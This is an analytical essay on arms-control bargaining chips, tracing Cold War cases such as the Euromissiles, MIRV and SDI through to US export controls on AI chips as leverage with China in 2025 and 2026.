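Even as a single case, the Euromissiles disprove two sweeping claims. The Christian Science Monitor's *Euromissiles as bargaining chips* argued in January 1984 that such weapons delay talks, harden the rival's position and stay in the arsenal for good. It cited Brezhnev's October 1979 offer to reduce Soviet medium-range missiles if NATO deployed no new ones. Fewer than 100 SS-20s were then aimed at Western Europe, and according to the article, Moscow had not made as good an offer since. The argument looked strong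 at the time because the Soviet delegation had walked out of the Geneva talks. But less than four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all the missiles in question. The walkout, in turn, disproves the opposite claim, that building weapons reliably brings a rival to the table.

We can learn more from changes within one case than from comparisons between cases, because most of the people and circumstances stay the same. Laird and Packard asked for more in exchange for Safeguard once its prospects in Congress improved. The Pentagon became less willing to limit the cruise missile as it found missions for the weapon. Meeting records and memoranda also show some of their reasons. This is good evidence that entrenchment happens, but we can't use it to estimate how often a bargaining chip will succeed.

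### Nuclear weapons after New START

The argument regained practical importance as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, approached its end. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Cooper had proposed that the United States put 25 to 50 more warheads on its existing missiles once the treaty expired. He also wanted the country to continue developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines, study a new heavy ICBM and send more conventional medium-range missiles to Asia and Europe.

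At the same time, Washington would propose a treaty setting equal limits for the United States, Russia and China, at or below present American levels, on all weapons that are deployed or could be deployed quickly. The plan pairs weapons with treaty terms, so it resembles NATO's 1979 decision more than the case for MX. But the terms would not require the United States to give up every new weapon. Cooper's list of types to ban or restrict includes very heavy ICBMs but not sea-launched cruise missiles, which would presumably just count towards the total.

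It is also uncertain whether China would want to bargain. In 2023 a Chinese embassy spokesman said that China's nuclear strength was "far from being on par" with that of the United States and Russia, and that it was not yet time for China to join talks. Cooper cites estimates of a little over 500 Chinese weapons and about 3,700 American ones. Under an agreement, China would have to stop far short of equality or obtain deep American cuts, and another 50 American warheads would hardly change that choice.

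The sea-launched cruise missile has already served as a bargaining chip. Trump's first administration proposed it in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might reconsider if Russia reduced its tactical nuclear weapons, returned to compliance with its arms control obligations and changed other conduct. Russia did not meet those terms. President Joe Biden tried to cancel the missile in 2022 without a Russian concession, but Congress continued to fund it. A president who wanted to trade it would now need to persuade its supporters in Congress.

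Golden Dome, the nationwide missile defence that Trump ordered in 2025, looks more like SDI. Russia and China have both objected to it, so they probably want it limited. But Trump presented it as protection for Americans, and when he announced it he named no concession that would stop it. Until an American government names one, Moscow and Beijing have more reason to prepare countermeasures than to make an offer.

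## When a bargaining chip provokes a counter-buildup

A bargaining chip provokes a counter-buildup when the rival starts preparing weapons or substitutes of its own instead of making an offer. Robert McNamara expected this response to almost any new strategic weapon. At a lunch in June 1967, he explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021). That September he generalised the argument, saying that any nuclear build-up by either superpower, or even a realistic prospect of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014). He called this the action-reaction phenomenon and said that it fuelled the arms race.

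The argument assumes that governments plan cautiously. Weapons take years to build, so each government has to guess what the other will have when its own are ready. McNamara thought a planner had to assume the "worst plausible case". In December 1962 he had advised President Kennedy to work out what strategic forces the country required, then "double it and buy it". If both governments do this, each one's margin of safety looks like a threat to the other. George Rathjens warned in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (1969) that recent American and Soviet decisions might leave both countries less secure. He thought they could not curb the race until each was less uncertain about the other's intentions and capabilities.

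If the thesis is right, a bargaining chip will often fail because the rival can't risk waiting for the talks to end. The rival starts responding when the program becomes a realistic prospect, which is also when the program begins to have bargaining value. Paul Warnke, later Carter's chief arms negotiator, drew this conclusion, writing that buying unnecessary weapons for bargaining strength would produce "only a comparable response from the other side".

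### Telling a reaction from an existing plan

A Soviet weapon that appeared after an American one may not have been a response to it. Soviet designers may have been working on theirs for years, or their factories may have needed the next order. The date of the decision to develop a weapon is better evidence of whether it was a response than the date of deployment. Internal papers from the time are better still, because officials later had reasons to blame the other side or to deny that it had influenced them.

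A weapon's design can also help identify whether it was built as a reaction. A decoy meant to fool a space-based sensor makes little sense without a space-based defence, whereas a larger missile has many uses. Finally, a true reaction should slow when its cause goes away. This test is imperfect because a program that began as a reaction can become entrenched, as the American MIRV program did when the ABM Treaty removed most of its original purpose.

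### MIRV and the larger Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union put its MIRVs on larger missiles than the United States did. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads. Among the new Soviet missiles, the SS-17 carried four, the SS-19 six, and the SS-18 eight or ten.

In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) reconstructed the Soviet force from the papers of the party official Vitaly Kataev. The table multiplies Podvig's deployment figures by the number of warheads each type carried.

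| Year | Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs | Warheads on those missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0 | 0 |
| 1974 | 10 | 80 |
| 1976 | 204 | 1,268 |
| 1984 | 778 | 5,500 |

The American ICBM force had about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s, and the United States deployed no new type of ICBM until MX in 1986. It kept its overall lead in strategic warheads because it had so many on submarines and bombers.

American officials worried most about their silos. In 1981 the intelligence agencies estimated that a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force, rising to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. They estimated that the latest Soviet missiles had a median miss distance of 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners, working from their own flight tests, put it at 350 to 400 metres. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability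 reported in the early 1980s.

The difference matters because a silo's chance of surviving depends on the square of the miss distance. In the standard formula, the chance of surviving one warhead is 0.5 raised to the power (r/m)², where r is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and m is the median miss distance. Suppose the 63 per cent chance of destruction in the earlier Bunn and Tsipis example assumed a median miss of 250 metres. With a median miss of 375 metres, one warhead would have about a 36 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and two would have about a 59 per cent chance instead of 86.

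The dates are consistent with a Soviet reaction to American MIRVs. Soviet designers began work on the SS-18 in 1969 and on the other two missiles in 1970, after the first American flight test in August 1968. But in those years Soviet leaders were also arguing, in what participants called the "small civil war", about whether to keep a vulnerable force that was useful mainly for striking first. The leadership decided to put multiple warheads in hardened silos so that more would survive to retaliate. Podvig writes that the leadership approved three missiles largely to satisfy the design bureaus and save money on converting silos.

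Soviet plans from that period called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and no growth afterwards. The 1984 force had about 6,450, counting every warhead. The Soviet Union had built almost exactly what it had planned, although American intelligence was predicting about 10,000 by 1988.

This doesn't rule out American influence, since Soviet officials drew up the plans just as the United States was testing MIRV. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which plausibly concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons it built depended mainly on the needs of its own defence industry. If so, a MIRV ban in 1969 might have prevented the Soviet warheads, but building fewer American weapons after 1970 would probably have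 changed little.

The next American step was more clearly a reaction. Fear that Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman silos helped justify MX and Trident II, a more accurate submarine missile. MIRV, the American response to Soviet missile defences, had contributed to a Soviet build-up, which the United States then met with a new bargaining chip.

### Cruise missiles and air defences

The cruise missile is a less clear case because the Soviet Union had naval cruise missiles first. Ambassador Dobrynin had threatened two responses in 1975, and new Soviet cruise missiles are the easier one to trace. By the mid-1980s, Soviet bombers carried a long-range cruise missile. Podvig also found Soviet research from the 1980s on low-flying missiles and on making cruise missiles harder for radar to detect, as well as a project to launch them from heavy helicopters.

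The other response was more air defence, but the American missiles' effect on Soviet spending there is harder to show. The estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion was only an American forecast, and Podvig warns that all estimates of Soviet program costs are very unreliable. The Soviet Union also had to defend against American bombers, so it would have kept improving its air defences even without the missiles.

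Better air defences would have reduced the threat from American cruise missiles, but their great expense gave Moscow a reason to prefer limits on the missiles. Soviet cruise missiles could not stop American ones, but they could threaten the United States, as Kissinger had feared, and give Moscow something to trade.

### Soviet answers to the Strategic Defense Initiative

Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that writing on SDI has relied almost entirely on American sources. The Kataev papers, which help fill this gap, show that the Soviet Union first planned projects resembling the American ones and then turned to cheaper ways of defeating them.

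On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs. D-20 covered ground-based missile defences, and SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The programs were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a layered defence, but the leadership did not commit to deploying one. Most of the projects predated the programs. SK-1000 included the Mir space station and nearly every satellite and launcher then in development, probably because association with SDI made it easier for the industry to get money.

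The emphasis changed after the Reykjavik summit. Two days after it ended, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures, and in the summer of 1987 the government approved two more programs. One of them, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), would help Soviet missiles get through a defence. Engineers studied shorter-burning engines, missiles that rotated to spread the heat of a laser, and new decoys. In one design, an SS-18 would release eight second stages early in its flight, giving the defence eight targets instead of one.

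The other program, Kontseptsiya-R, would attack the satellites that an American defence depended on. Soviet officials estimated that it would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 makes it look unusually cheap, because SK-1000 contained much of the Soviet space program. But even the comparison with D-20 suggests that attacking an American defence was far cheaper than building a Soviet one.

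| Project | Begun or approved | Type of answer | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skif, a laser in orbit | 1976 | Like for like | Mock-up failed to reach orbit in May 1987; work stopped by September |
| A-135, missile defence of Moscow | 1978 | Like for like | Trial service from December 1989 |
| Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket carried by a MiG-31 fighter | November 1984 | Like for like, but aimed at matching the American F-15 weapon | Never flight-tested |
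| IS-MU, an improved satellite interceptor | By 1984 | Countermeasure | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
| Naryad-V, a satellite interceptor launched by an SS-19 | 1985 | Countermeasure | One suborbital test, in November 1990 |
| Albatros, a missile with a gliding warhead | February 1987 | Countermeasure | Missile cancelled in 1989; warhead survived |

Kontakt is the clearest reaction in the table, but it was a response to the American F-15 weapon rather than to SDI. The Soviet government approved it on 27 November 1984, two weeks after the second test of that weapon, and the industry argued openly that the Soviet Union needed a similar system. Skif had begun seven years before Reagan's speech, so it did not start as a response to SDI, although it looks like one.

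Arms control also restrained the counter-buildup. In February 1987 Soviet officials cancelled Skif's planned target-tracking experiments, apparently because testing weapons in orbit would have undercut their demand that the United States keep such tests on the ground. Podvig thinks the failure of Skif's launch in May probably saved Moscow from a diplomatic setback.

The Soviet Union deployed none of the Protivodeystviye countermeasures. They were mostly plans in case the talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. But some of the work long outlasted SDI. Soviet engineers tested the gliding warhead twice in 1990. Russia flew it again in February 2004, two years after the United States had left the treaty, and presented it as an answer to new American defences. It has since deployed a gliding warhead called Avangard. The Topol-M began in 1989 as a single-warhead replacement for the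 cancelled Albatros missile. Russia put it into silos in 1997 and on road vehicles in 2006.

SDI's supporters hoped that a defence would make Soviet leaders less willing to invest in large missiles. Podvig concludes that SDI instead encouraged work on missiles that could defeat a defence. The Soviet Union would have modernised its missiles anyway, but SDI affected which features its engineers worked on.

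### The case against the thesis

Albert Wohlstetter, who had argued in 1958 for forces that could survive an attack, rejected the idea that American exaggeration of Soviet forces drove the arms race. He collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that defense secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1972. The midpoint was too high in only two of them, and even the top of the range was too low in 42. In earlier years, American officials had overestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would soon have but underestimated its shorter-range missiles. Wohlstetter also calculated that American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, fell by about three-quarters between 1952 and 1976.

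His count is strong evidence against the claim that the United States always exaggerated. But it covers only launchers and bombers, and Podvig shows that later American estimates of Soviet accuracy and warheads were too high. Spending is also a poor measure of how threatening a force looks to a rival. MIRV added warheads cheaply, so the American threat to Soviet targets could grow while the budget shrank.

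Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, made the best-known objection in testimony to the House Budget Committee in 1979. He said Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Podvig's evidence broadly supports him on the quantity of Soviet weapons, though it points to industrial inertia more than to a drive for superiority. Brown was also talking about spending, which might have continued at the same rate even if American decisions changed what Moscow bought. When he advised Carter on anti-satellite weapons a year earlier, he had assumed that Moscow paid attention to American programs.

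Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the United States and the Soviet Union influenced each other but deny that the United States was ever the main cause of an arms race. They find almost no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. Their best example is the ABM Treaty. Kissinger told the Senate in 1972 that the treaty would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles, yet the Soviet build-up continued. William Odom, a retired American general, concluded from a Soviet official's comments that the treaty had allowed Moscow to build more offensive weapons than it otherwise would have.

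This is a serious problem for McNamara's claim that limits on defences would remove the reason for more missiles. It is a weaker defence of American conduct, because the United States also kept adding MIRVs after 1972. Trachtenberg and colleagues examine eight turning points but leave out the American decision to deploy MIRV, where the case that the United States led is strongest. They also quote the Pentagon's history of the competition, which found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping generalisations about action-reaction cycles or Soviet designs. That fits the evidence better than either McNamara's "necessarily" or the claim that the Soviet Union went its own way.

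### What a counter does to the bargain

As the earlier illustration showed, a cheap enough countermeasure makes a deal impossible. Soviet plans for countermeasures in 1987 similarly reduced the bargaining value of SDI. The rival doesn't have to build the countermeasure, as long as its leaders are confident that they could. China's development of its own AI chips could reduce the value of American export controls in the same way.

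Once the rival has paid for an effective countermeasure, it has little reason to offer anything for the original weapon. If the holder also wants the countermeasure removed, it has to offer another concession. The United States faced this problem with MIRV, when Kissinger had to consider giving up Trident or the B-1 for limits that a halt in American tests might have secured in 1969.

A weapon built in response to a bargaining chip can also become hard to cancel. In 1989 and 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry tried several times to cancel the IS-MU interceptor to strengthen its negotiating position. The defence industry replied that the country needed the weapon to destroy American satellites, or as leverage in the talks. The industry won, and the interceptor entered service three years after the United States cancelled the F-15 weapon.

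However, a counter-buildup does not always prevent a trade. The Soviet Union responded to NATO's missiles in 1983 by building more SS-20 bases, yet four years later it agreed to give up the whole SS-20 force. The additional SS-20s threatened Western Europe but could not protect Soviet command posts from Pershing II, so Soviet leaders still had a reason to trade for its removal.

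## Export controls on AI chips as leverage: what has been offered and traded since 2025

China has answered American export controls with controls of its own, much as the Soviet Union usually answered American weapons with weapons. China's controls are mainly on rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in phones, electric vehicles and weapons. Since 2025 the two governments have several times eased some of their controls in return for the other side doing the same. They have also reached two modest understandings about AI, but there is no public evidence that the United States relaxed any export control to get them.

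### The official position

American law allows export controls on national security and foreign policy grounds, and the Biden administration defended its 2022 controls on AI chips strictly as a security measure. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that export controls "were never treated as bargaining chips" before the recent trade war. Governments changed them when a rival's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed.

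The United States had generally refused to negotiate over its security export controls, and China disliked this. One exception came in 2018, when President Trump eased a ban on selling American parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, while the two governments were negotiating over trade. In July 2025 Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that Beijing had tried for more than 40 years to make the controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded," according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

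### The H20 and the magnets

Padilla was writing about the H20, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed to stay within the limits on sales to China. It has much less computing power than Nvidia's best products but works with the same software. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence "for the indefinite future" to sell the H20 to China, because buyers might use it in a supercomputer there. Nvidia expected to lose $15 billion in revenue.

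Trump had also raised tariffs sharply that month, and China responded by requiring licences to export several rare earths. In mid-May, after the Commerce Department issued guidance on AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, China stopped exporting rare earths altogether. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. CSIS sees no clear security reason for the restriction on ethane.

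The restrictions on software and ethane are the clearest bargaining chips in this record. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in an interview with Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025) that once China delivered rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures". The United States lifted the software restriction within weeks. Even this brief restriction had a lasting downside, because Beijing moved funding to Chinese developers of such software and, according to CSIS, felt no less urgency about replacing the American products after the restriction ended.

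Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the H20 was part of the same bargain. On 11 June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate subcommittee, "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths." He cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was tightening its controls (Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025)). In mid-July Nvidia announced that it would soon resume H20 sales, and Bessent said the chip had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where the two governments had held trade talks. He called the outcome "part of a mosaic". Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025).

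Cold War officials often told Congress that a weapon was a bargaining chip in order to get money for it. In June, Bessent told Congress that the restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip was not a bargaining chip, and five weeks later he said it was. Neither statement is very reliable. In June he was answering a sceptical senator, and in July lawmakers from both parties were attacking the decision to resume sales, so the administration had a reason to say it had received something in return. Bessent also justified the decision in July by saying that Huawei already made an equivalent AI chip and a ban would only hurt Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days before the announcement that sales would resume.

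Better evidence comes from before the release. On 9 June, a senior administration official said the United States was willing to lift controls on certain semiconductors if China approved exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. CSIS also lists H20 sales among the American concessions in the June agreement. The H20 was therefore probably part of the exchange, although nobody has shown how much China conceded in return for it. It is also unclear whether the administration restricted the H20 in April with a trade in mind.

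The administration also obtained money in August, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI-chip sales in China (Fortune 2025). The money came from American companies, and China conceded nothing. Bessent said the United States could negotiate over the H20 because it presented no national security issue (Export Compliance Daily 2025), but the government had restricted the same chip on security grounds four months earlier. Huawei's progress in those months might reconcile the two positions, but it would have had to be very fast.

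### The rule on subsidiaries

At the end of September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Previously, a blacklisted company could often buy American technology through a subsidiary that was not on the list. About two weeks later China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Like the American rules on AI chips, they applied to some goods made in other countries, in this case those containing Chinese rare earths.

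Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) also lists Chinese promises to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl and to end retaliation against American semiconductor companies. China separately suspended a 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. None of the published terms concerned AI.

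The White House said that China would "effectively eliminate" its rare-earth controls, but Lowenkron (2025) more accurately described the commitment as an effective suspension of the additional controls. A year later, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to a Reuters analysis in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

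Each government had suspended a measure that was only weeks old and could reinstate it. They have since renewed the arrangement for short periods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, citing the latest trade consultations.

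The subsidiaries rule is more of a bargaining chip now than when the Bureau issued it. It returns automatically unless the United States acts, so each extension of the suspension is a new concession that Washington can offer or withhold.

The United States also seems to have held back new controls as a concession. CSIS reports that after the meeting in South Korea the government in effect paused all export-control actions that might affect China. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington refrains from new technology restrictions while China keeps critical minerals flowing. Because the terms are unpublished, the two governments could easily disagree about what would violate them.

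### Licences for the H200, and few orders

Nvidia's H200 is a more powerful AI chip than its H20, though no longer one of the company's best. In December 2025 the news site TechCentral reported that China would get the H200, "but not without paying Washington first". In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the chip and began to judge each application separately.

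Shortly after Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the United States cleared H200 sales to several large Chinese technology companies, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said of the meeting, "We did not talk about chip export controls." He added that whether to allow the purchases was a "sovereign decision" for China.

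The timing suggests that the H200 licences were a gesture of goodwill. China may have given something in private, but no official has named a Chinese concession, and Greer's account implies that the United States did not ask for one. On this evidence, the licences were a unilateral concession, much like Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb.

China has made little use of them. On 20 November 2026 Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" and said that the Chinese were trying to develop their own AI chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Chinese companies had rushed to order the H20 in July 2025, so the shortage of orders probably reflects government policy more than a lack of interest from companies. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, reports that Beijing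 has warned companies not to buy American AI chips. The Chinese government apparently values access to the H200 less than its companies would.

### A channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 Xi spent three days in Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also extended the trade truce by two months.

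The channel and the truce came out of the same visit, but neither government described one as given in exchange for the other. The channel helps both countries contact each other after an accident without restricting what either can do. It is therefore little evidence of what China would want in return for a promise that would restrict it, such as limits on training AI models.

### The remote-access rule

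American controls had long restricted shipments of AI chips to China but left Chinese companies free to rent computing power from data centres elsewhere. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule against such rentals. It was the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia that had led Huang to resign (Dille 2026, in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

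Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how it works:

- Suppliers need a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries.
- The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines an AI chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them.
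- Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several sites.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.
- Shipments of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

Stan notes two exceptions: Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States and use foreign data centres for systems that recommend content.

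The Bureau gave a security rationale, saying the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The rule came three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen and could have been meant as leverage, but the administration named no concession that would end it, and the Nvidia scandal explains the timing at least as well. After the summit, Bessent treated the matter as settled, saying "the remote access has been curtailed".

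China's foreign ministry said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides" and promised necessary measures in response. The complaint is some evidence for the unwritten bargain, because it makes sense only if Beijing believed the truce covered new technology controls. Beijing could also have retaliated easily by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire as scheduled on 27 November.

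China instead extended its suspension of some export controls on dual-use items until 27 January 2027, keeping its leverage for later (Wang 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). It announced the extension on 24 November, a day after the US Commerce Department blacklisted seven more companies in Southeast Asia, including one under investigation for supplying computing power to Chinese customers. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step." Congress had funded the MX missile in instalments for a similar reason.

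### The Shenzhen summit

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Reuters mentions other safeguards but doesn't specify them.

The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026), but it did not mention AI-chip controls, rare earths or the truce. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

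Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries over AI. If so, the United States obtained a Chinese promise about AI while tightening its controls. The controls did not prevent an agreement, but each side gave up little. Both made the same promise, and neither has published a text or explained what counts as a "major" operation or how the other could check. A government may not need a concession in return for such a limited promise.

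Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They are likely to focus on another extension of the truce, which expires on 10 January, and on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of imports from each country. Shen did not expect much progress beyond stability. None of the published plans for Miami links AI-chip controls to commitments on AI.

American policy could still change. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares a transactional approach, in which Chinese companies would rent computing power through large American cloud providers, with strict enforcement and an end to H200 licences. It describes a muddled policy between the two as most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. Supporters of looser controls hope to gain revenue and keep China dependent on American technology, so even under a more transactional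 policy, Washington might not ask China for anything on AI.

### What the controls bought

The table lists the episodes in chronological order. "Traded for minerals" means that China's main concession in return was on mineral exports. The 2025 deals also covered tariffs.

| Episode | From the United States | From China | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor-design software and ethane, 2025 | Lifted new restrictions | Promised rare-earth licences | Bargaining chip, traded for minerals |
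| H20, 2025 | Allowed sales again | Part of the same exchange | Probably a bargaining chip, traded for minerals |
| Subsidiaries rule, since November 2025 | Suspended it, now until 10 January 2027 | Suspended its broader rare-earth controls | Bargaining chip, traded for minerals a few months at a time |
| H200, since January 2026 | Granted licences | Nothing known | Concession without a return |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Joined the channel | Joined the channel | Mutual agreement; no controls traded |
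| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Tightened controls | Nothing | Security measure with no stated price |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Made a promise | Made the same promise | Mutual agreement; no controls traded |

Some of these labels could change if the governments released more records. Private understandings clearly matter in this relationship, and Bessent's two accounts of the H20 show that a public denial proves little. A hidden trade of export controls for AI commitments is still unlikely, because China's commitments have been too small to require a US concession.

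In 2025 the United States departed from its official position that export controls are not for trade. Its handling of the remote-access rule has so far been largely consistent with that position, but the subsidiaries rule also began as a security measure, and the United States suspended it within six weeks of issuing it. Washington has not yet told Beijing which commitment on AI would end a control, whereas in 1979 NATO told Moscow what might lead NATO to deploy fewer missiles.

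## Where export controls resemble bargaining-chip weapons and where they do not

Some people outside the US government have proposed the kind of offer Washington has not yet made. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow its AI development under a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

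A related argument applies to the controls already in force. The United States should keep its controls on AI chips so that it can trade them for verified limits on AI, because China would then have to choose between an agreement and a race it expects to lose. The argument needs a premise for each of the five conditions:

- Demand: China wants American computing power enough to accept limits on its AI development.
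- Credibility: China expects the United States to keep and enforce the controls if there is no deal.
- Expendability: the United States would relax the controls in return for the limits.
- No cheaper answer: China cannot make, smuggle or do without the AI chips for less than the limits would cost it.
- Enforceable exchange: each government can check what the other does and has a reason to keep its side of the deal.

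### What China wants and expects

The usual objection to the premise about demand is that China no longer wants American AI chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States had got little in return for H200 sales and that "China doesn't even want them". Orders have been scarce since then, which supports the objection.

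Other evidence, however, suggests that Chinese buyers do want American chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reported Chinese orders for more than two million H200s. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which advocates banning all sales of advanced AI chips to China, cites $16 billion in Chinese orders for American products. Companies can cancel orders, so smuggling is better evidence. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia AI chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If an H200 and its share of the servers and cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, that is equivalent to about a million H200s.

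Chinese companies clearly want the computing power. Their government seems to want it too, but without depending on a supplier that can cut it off. China's commerce ministry objected to the remote-access rule the day after Washington issued it, even though the government was discouraging companies from buying the H200.

It is less certain that Beijing would accept limits on AI in return. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The Cold War precedent may also discourage Chinese officials. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This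 is one anecdote from an opinion column, but a Chinese official could easily read the INF Treaty and START as concessions by a country in decline.

American policy has also given Beijing reasons to wait. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it "inconsistent and mercurial". In May 2025 Trump scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's broadest attempt to restrict access to American AI chips. He later allowed H200 sales with a 25 per cent tariff, while Congress worked on a bill to make companies verify where their AI chips are. Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026) reports that Trump first asked for 20 per cent of the revenue from AI-chip sales to China and settled for 15 after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive. If Washington will relax controls for money or minerals, Beijing has little reason to offer limits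 on AI.

The controls have looked firmer since November. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised further tightening if the government confirms that the most advanced AI chips have reached China. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects bipartisan support for export-control legislation in the next Congress. A law would be more credible than a rule the administration can suspend within weeks, but it would be harder for a president to trade away. The same conflict between credibility and expendability complicated the Cold War programs.

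### What Washington would be giving up

Many supporters of the controls want to keep them whatever China offers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as half of a strategy to widen the American lead in computing power and reach artificial general intelligence first. Strategists who think this way expect the winner to dominate for a century. For them, the value of keeping the controls (K in the earlier illustration) exceeds that of any concession China could make.

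Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development while keeping export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that AI was beginning to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed that companies, then democratic governments, and finally governments worldwide coordinate to slow the pace, and he asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

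The reasoning behind this position, as Rhodium Group summarises it, is that if advanced AI is powerful and dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. The controls slow China somewhat without its consent.

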